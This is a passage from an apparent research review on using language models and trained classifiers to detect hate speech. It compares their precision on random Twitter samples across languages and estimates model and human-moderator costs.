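Rewording a prompt can make a model stricter or more lenient, but only in unpredictable jumps, whereas developers can move a trained classifier's threshold gradually. Mistral caught 91% of offensive Danish posts at a precision of 0.14 when the prompt gave the definition, but 26% at a precision of 0.22 when it gave a list of rules. The platform has no setting that would produce a result halfway between the two.

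Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic recommend adjusting the threshold, but their models returned only 0 or 1, so there was no threshold to adjust. If a service doesn't reveal the probability of each answer, a platform could get a score by asking the same question ten times with some randomness and counting the positive answers, at ten times the cost. Asking the model how confident it is may not help much, because research on English cited by Adl Zarabi and colleagues found that these scores tend to fall in a narrow range.

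Another option is to combine models, as Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic suggest. If a platform flagged every comment that either GPT-4.1 without context or GPT-3.5 Turbo with context classified as toxic, it would catch at least 79% of toxic comments and wrongly flag between 21% and 25% of harmless ones.

### Older, smaller and newer models

Most published gaps between prompting and training were measured on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters or on GPT-4o, so they may not hold for today's strongest models. Smaller models are also less consistent. In the Urdu study, the two small open models changed their labels after translation much more often than the three commercial ones.

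The Balkan study offers a rare comparison of two generations of OpenAI models on the same comments with the same prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 both had an F1 of 0.72 without context, and in Croatian the newer model scored 5 points lower. However, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 4% of harmless comments, compared with 15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while its recall was 7 points lower. The balanced test set hid most of the improvement. At 5% prevalence, GPT-4.1 would have an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

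Stronger zero-shot models will probably make fewer mistakes caused by poor knowledge of a language, but part of the gap between them and specialised models may remain until the prompt includes the annotators' rules. Specialised models are improving too, since developers can fine-tune newer models.

Hosted models can also become unavailable. Two services withdrew access to the Llama and Qwen models before Kara-Isitt and colleagues could repeat part of their experiment. A platform that relies on such a service has to test its prompt again whenever the model changes.

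### Cost per post

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic recorded what their requests cost at 2025 prices. Scaled up to a million comments, the costs are as follows:

| Model | Comment only | With context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $78 | $103 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $186 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1 | $296 | $394 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $2,888 | $3,668 |

These prices are for short prompts and one-digit answers. Ten examples in the prompt would make each request several times longer, and a model that writes out its reasoning could produce hundreds of tokens per comment. Text also costs more to process in languages that the tokeniser splits into more pieces. Even in Danish, words with æ, ø or å take 40–68% more tokens than other words.

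A small trained classifier costs far less to run but needs labelled training data first. If a rented graphics processor costs $2 an hour and an encoder classifies 400 posts a second on it, a million posts cost about $1.40. If three annotators each label 5,000 posts at 10 cents a label, the training data costs $1,500. The savings over GPT-4.1 without context would cover the cost of the labels after about five million posts. A large platform could process that many within a day, though a small forum might never do so.

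Mistakes can cost much more than the model itself. Among a million comments, 5% of them toxic, GPT-4.1 would wrongly flag about 106,000 fewer than GPT-3.5 Turbo but miss about 3,300 more toxic ones. If a human checked every flag at 5 cents each, having fewer false alarms would save about $5,300 in review costs, for an extra $218 in model fees.

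## Performance on random samples of real posts

Most scores so far come from test sets with a much higher share of harmful posts than a platform has. To learn how a model does on ordinary posts, researchers have to label posts drawn at random, and few have done so on a large scale. The best evidence comes from three studies of Twitter led by Manuel Tonneau. On random tweets, every model tested would either miss much of the hate or flag many more harmless tweets than hateful ones. Trained models are still useful for ranking tweets so that human moderators know which to check first.

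### Why curated test sets contain so much hate

Researchers usually search for slurs and the names of targeted groups, then label the posts they find, so that they don't spend nearly all their budget on harmless ones.

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, labelled a keyword sample and a random sample from Nigerian Twitter. For the keyword sample, they searched for 89 words associated with hate and 45 words for groups that Nigerians often attack, and about a third of the 1,607 tweets they labelled were hateful. In the random sample of 30,000 tweets, only 0.16%, or about 48, were hateful. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 310,000 random tweets to find 500 hateful ones, compared with about 1,500 from the keyword search.

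Searching by keyword also changes the kind of hate in the dataset. More than 92% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained a search word, compared with three of the 48 (about 6%) in the random sample. A classifier could therefore do well on the keyword sample by learning a list of words that misses almost all the hate on the platform.

The best model in *NaijaHate* had an average precision of 83–90% on the curated samples and 34% on the random one. A classifier trained on American posts scored 84% on other posts from its own dataset but 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. On the same tweets, GPT-3.5 scored 3.1% when prompted zero-shot, and DeBERTaV3, an encoder fine-tuned on the Nigerian data, scored 29.7%. Local labels therefore helped far more than American labels or zero-shot prompting.

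### HATEDAY

The first large test across languages uses an unusually complete set of tweets from *Just Another Day on Twitter*. Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023) collected a full 24 hours of public tweets from 20 and 21 September 2022, gathering each second's tweets separately, ten minutes after people posted them. The set contains 374,937,971 tweets, about half of them retweets.

To build *HATEDAY* (2024), Tonneau and colleagues removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four countries, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label became final. The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

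The researchers tested the same models on three kinds of data. Mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's constructed sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets in *HATEDAY*. Part of this drop occurs because hateful posts are much rarer in the random tweets. A random ordering would score about 70% on HateCheck but less than 1% on *HATEDAY*. Compared with chance, the models did better on the random tweets than the raw scores suggest, but harmless tweets still outnumbered hateful ones among those the models rated most likely to be hateful.

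The table gives average precision on the random tweets. Llama and Aya are open language models from 2024, both prompted zero-shot. The third column shows the best of up to five open-source classifiers for each language or country. Perspective API, a widely used Google service also based on trained classifiers, scores text for toxicity and attacks on identity.

| Sample | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya 23 8B | Best open-source classifier | Perspective API |
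|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| French | 7.3% | 5.3% | 16.0% | 37.7% |
| German | 5.8% | 5.9% | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| Arabic | 1.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Indonesian | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Turkish | 2.9% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| United States | 4.9% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 12.3% |
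| India | 13.4% | 10.4% | 7.8% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 2.6% | 1.6% | 30.9% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | 1.5% | 0.8% | – | 9.1% |

Average precision for the best model in each language is 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The overall mean is only 9.4% because it includes the weaker models too. Academic scores did not predict these results well. For example, the Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on academic datasets but 3.5% on random tweets.

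Trained models usually beat the prompted ones. The best open-source classifier falls behind only in Turkish, where the researchers found just one to test, and in India, where the five candidates were trained to detect abuse in general rather than hate. Perspective API beats both prompted models in every row, although its 2-point lead over Aya in Turkish is well within the margin of error.

The comparison puts the prompted models at some disadvantage. The researchers ran one short prompt three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This allows only four possible scores, so thousands of tweets tie, while a trained classifier can rank them more finely. The prompt also didn't define hate, and both prompted models are small.

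Nigeria has the strongest result for a local classifier, but there are two reasons for caution. The classifier came from the *NaijaHate* project, and *HATEDAY*'s annotation guidelines drew partly on the same definition of hate. The classifier's published margin of error is also only 1.3 points, compared with 6.5 for Perspective on the same tweets. A sample with so few hateful tweets should give a much wider margin than 1.3 points, so the figures may contain an error.

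### Offensive posts, quoted hate and missing context

Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms, because they share much of their vocabulary with hateful ones. In the *HATEDAY* samples, they are from 2.5 times (in French) to 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful tweets. On average, they made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest. A curated dataset with equal numbers of hateful and offensive posts would hide most of this problem.

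Some neutral tweets received high hate scores because they quoted hateful language. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Other tweets were replies that might have been hateful, but neither the model nor the annotators could determine this without the rest of the conversation. One reply mentions "illegal migrants" and adds only that "they say it themselves".

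The models also missed hate against some targets more than others. Political hate was over-represented among the missed tweets in ten of the 12 samples, and hate based on gender in seven. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, so classifiers have had few examples to learn from. Tonneau and colleagues found that scores were higher where the targets covered by academic datasets matched those in the random tweets (correlation of 0.76), but were not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. With only 12 samples, these findings are tentative, but they suggest that a platform should choose its training posts to match the groups its users attack.

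### GPT-5.1 and a stricter definition of hate

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 540,000 tweets from the same day. For each language and each country, the researchers drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a preference for those that quickly attracted likes, replies and shares. In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets (0.29%) were hateful.

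The 0.29% prevalence is less than half of *HATEDAY*'s 0.7%, mainly because the new study applied Twitter's own policy, which doesn't protect political groups. Political hate made up 66% of all German hate in *HATEDAY*. Removing it would lower the German figure from 1.0% to about 0.34%, and the new study found 0.25%. The new study's first author also checked every tweet with at least one "hateful" label and corrected some of the labels. The 0.29% also excludes the country samples, including India, which had the highest prevalence in *HATEDAY*.

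GPT-5.1 received a fuller prompt than the models in *HATEDAY*, with a definition of hate speech, descriptions of five forms of it and an instruction to classify merely offensive or political posts as non-hateful. The model still achieved high recall only with very low precision. The paper plots GPT-5.1's results for each language on a chart but doesn't give the numbers. The model answered only 1 or 0, so it has no average precision to compare with that of the trained models.

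When 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a model that catches 80% of them must wrongly flag no more than about one in 430 of the other tweets for at least half of its flags to be right. With GPT-4.1's error rates from the Balkan study, only 4% of flags would be right.

The supplement gives figures by language for the trained models, and Perspective API was the best of them in all eight. The last column divides Perspective API's average precision by the prevalence, which is roughly the average precision of a random ordering.

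| Language | Hateful tweets | Perspective's average precision | Multiple of a random ordering (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 31% | 50 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 2% | 4 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 28% | 90 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 8% | 30 |
| German | 0.25% | 12% | 50 |
| English | 0.19% | 11% | 60 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 8% | 65 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 21% | 200 |

Turkish, which Perspective didn't officially support when the researchers built *HATEDAY*, has by far the worst result. Indonesian also has a low average precision, but hateful tweets are so rare in its sample that the ranking is above chance by about the same multiple as the English one. The gap between European and other languages is therefore less uniform than the averages in *HATEDAY* suggest. These multiples are rough because the Portuguese sample contains only 32 hateful tweets and the Indonesian one 37.

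The Nigerian classifier also lost its lead. When the researchers tested it again on a new Nigerian sample, Perspective had the best score, with an average precision of only 5%. The classifier's own score therefore fell from 31% to 5% or less. The two studies used different labels, which may explain some of this fall but are unlikely to explain all of it. The evidence for using local classifiers on random posts now comes mainly from *NaijaHate*'s own test.

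### Ranking posts for human review

When hateful posts are this rare, classifying each post separately produces mostly false alarms. A model can instead rank the posts for a moderator, who reads from the top down and decides which are hateful. The ranking only has to place hateful posts above most others.

The trained models are much better at ranking than at classifying. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Tweets in that top 3.2% are about 16 times as likely to be hateful as tweets drawn at random (0.5 / 0.032). But a platform that deleted them automatically would remove more than 20 harmless tweets for each hateful one.

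These figures give a rough picture of one day's work:

1. About 185 million of the day's tweets were original posts rather than retweets. The eight languages supplied about 54% of these, or 99 million.
2. The researchers estimate that about 225,000 of them were hateful. This is 0.23%, slightly below the 0.29% average, because English has a low prevalence and by far the most tweets.
3. The top 3.2% of scores would make a queue of about 3.2 million tweets. If it held half of the hateful ones, about 112,000, one tweet in 28 would be hateful.
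4. The study assumes that a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and that three moderators read each tweet. Each moderator therefore accounts for 100 × 8 / 3 = 267 finished tweets a day.
5. Clearing the queue would take 3.2 million / 267, or about 12,000 moderators. With one moderator per tweet, it would take about 4,000.

This calculation pools the eight languages, although the quality of the rankings varies greatly between them. In *HATEDAY*, reviewing the top-ranked 10% of tweets caught 70–90% of hate in most samples but only 40% in Turkish. For English alone, that 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day.

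A prompted model could classify the posts in the queue before moderators see them, much as Kath and colleagues suggest using large models for doubtful cases. Tonneau and colleagues didn't test this. The task would be harder than judging random tweets because the queue contains the posts that most resemble hate. Of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores, 38% were offensive.

#### What the moderators would cost

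A platform may care more about how many people see hate than about how many hateful posts it removes. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the 11% with the most received 80% of all such reactions to hate. The researchers therefore used these early reactions as a measure of exposure, and also simulated a queue in which tweets are ranked by their hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus their number of early reactions.

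The table gives the number of moderators needed for all eight languages, at 100 tweets an hour, and their wages as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | Moderators per tweet | Total moderators | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
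| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

With three moderators per tweet, preventing exposure costs about half as much as reviewing 80% of hateful tweets, but most of the saving is in English, where the cost falls from 8.2% of revenue to 1.3%. At the study's wage of $20 an hour and 2,920 hours a year, that means about 1,100 English-language moderators instead of 7,100. The other seven languages together need about 20,000 moderators for either goal. In German, preventing exposure costs more than reviewing 80% of hateful tweets, at $20.7 million a year compared with $13.6 million.

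The researchers compare these costs with the maximum fines for failing to control harmful content, which are 6% of global revenue in the European Union and 10% in the United Kingdom. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would cost an amount between these two fines, while French and German together would cost 0.8% of revenue. Weak detection raises the cost most in Arabic and Turkish, but neither regulator requires a platform to moderate these languages worldwide, so the fines give platforms the least reason to spend money on the languages their models handle worst.

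With the staff that Twitter reported in 2023, the same method would have prevented about 24.5% of exposure on average across the six languages with published figures, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Meta's cuts to its review teams make this kind of triage harder to staff.

The simulation's labour estimate is conservative, since many platforms use one moderator per post, but its estimate of results is optimistic. It assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and act before anyone else sees it. The study's annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50), so real moderators would miss some hate and remove some harmless tweets. The wage bill also excludes the costs of training, management and software.

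### One platform, one day and eight large languages

*HATEDAY* and the 2026 study sample the same 24 hours, so the second is not an independent check of the first. That day fell during the protests in Iran after the death of Mahsa Amini, which accounted for 16.6% of the use of the most popular hashtags, according to Pfeffer and colleagues. A day with an election or a riot elsewhere would have produced different targets and perhaps more hate. The sample also predates Twitter's change of owners by a month. Both studies cover only text, so they provide little evidence about videos or images on other platforms.

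Platforms also have information that the researchers lacked, including user reports, users' past behaviour and the conversation around a post. Platforms' private models may also rank posts better than Perspective does. Each study used only one prompt, and there seem to be no results on random samples like these for models newer than GPT-5.1.

None of the eight languages is among those with the least text. The researchers chose languages that were common on Twitter and already had at least one academic hate-speech dataset, which excludes many of the languages where moderation is likely to be weakest. Even *NaijaHate* provides little evidence about smaller languages. Hausa makes up about 1% of Nigerian tweets, so a random sample of 30,000 contains about 300 Hausa tweets. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the expected number of hateful tweets among them is about 0.5. Measuring recall in Hausa would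 require labelling hundreds of thousands of randomly sampled Hausa tweets.
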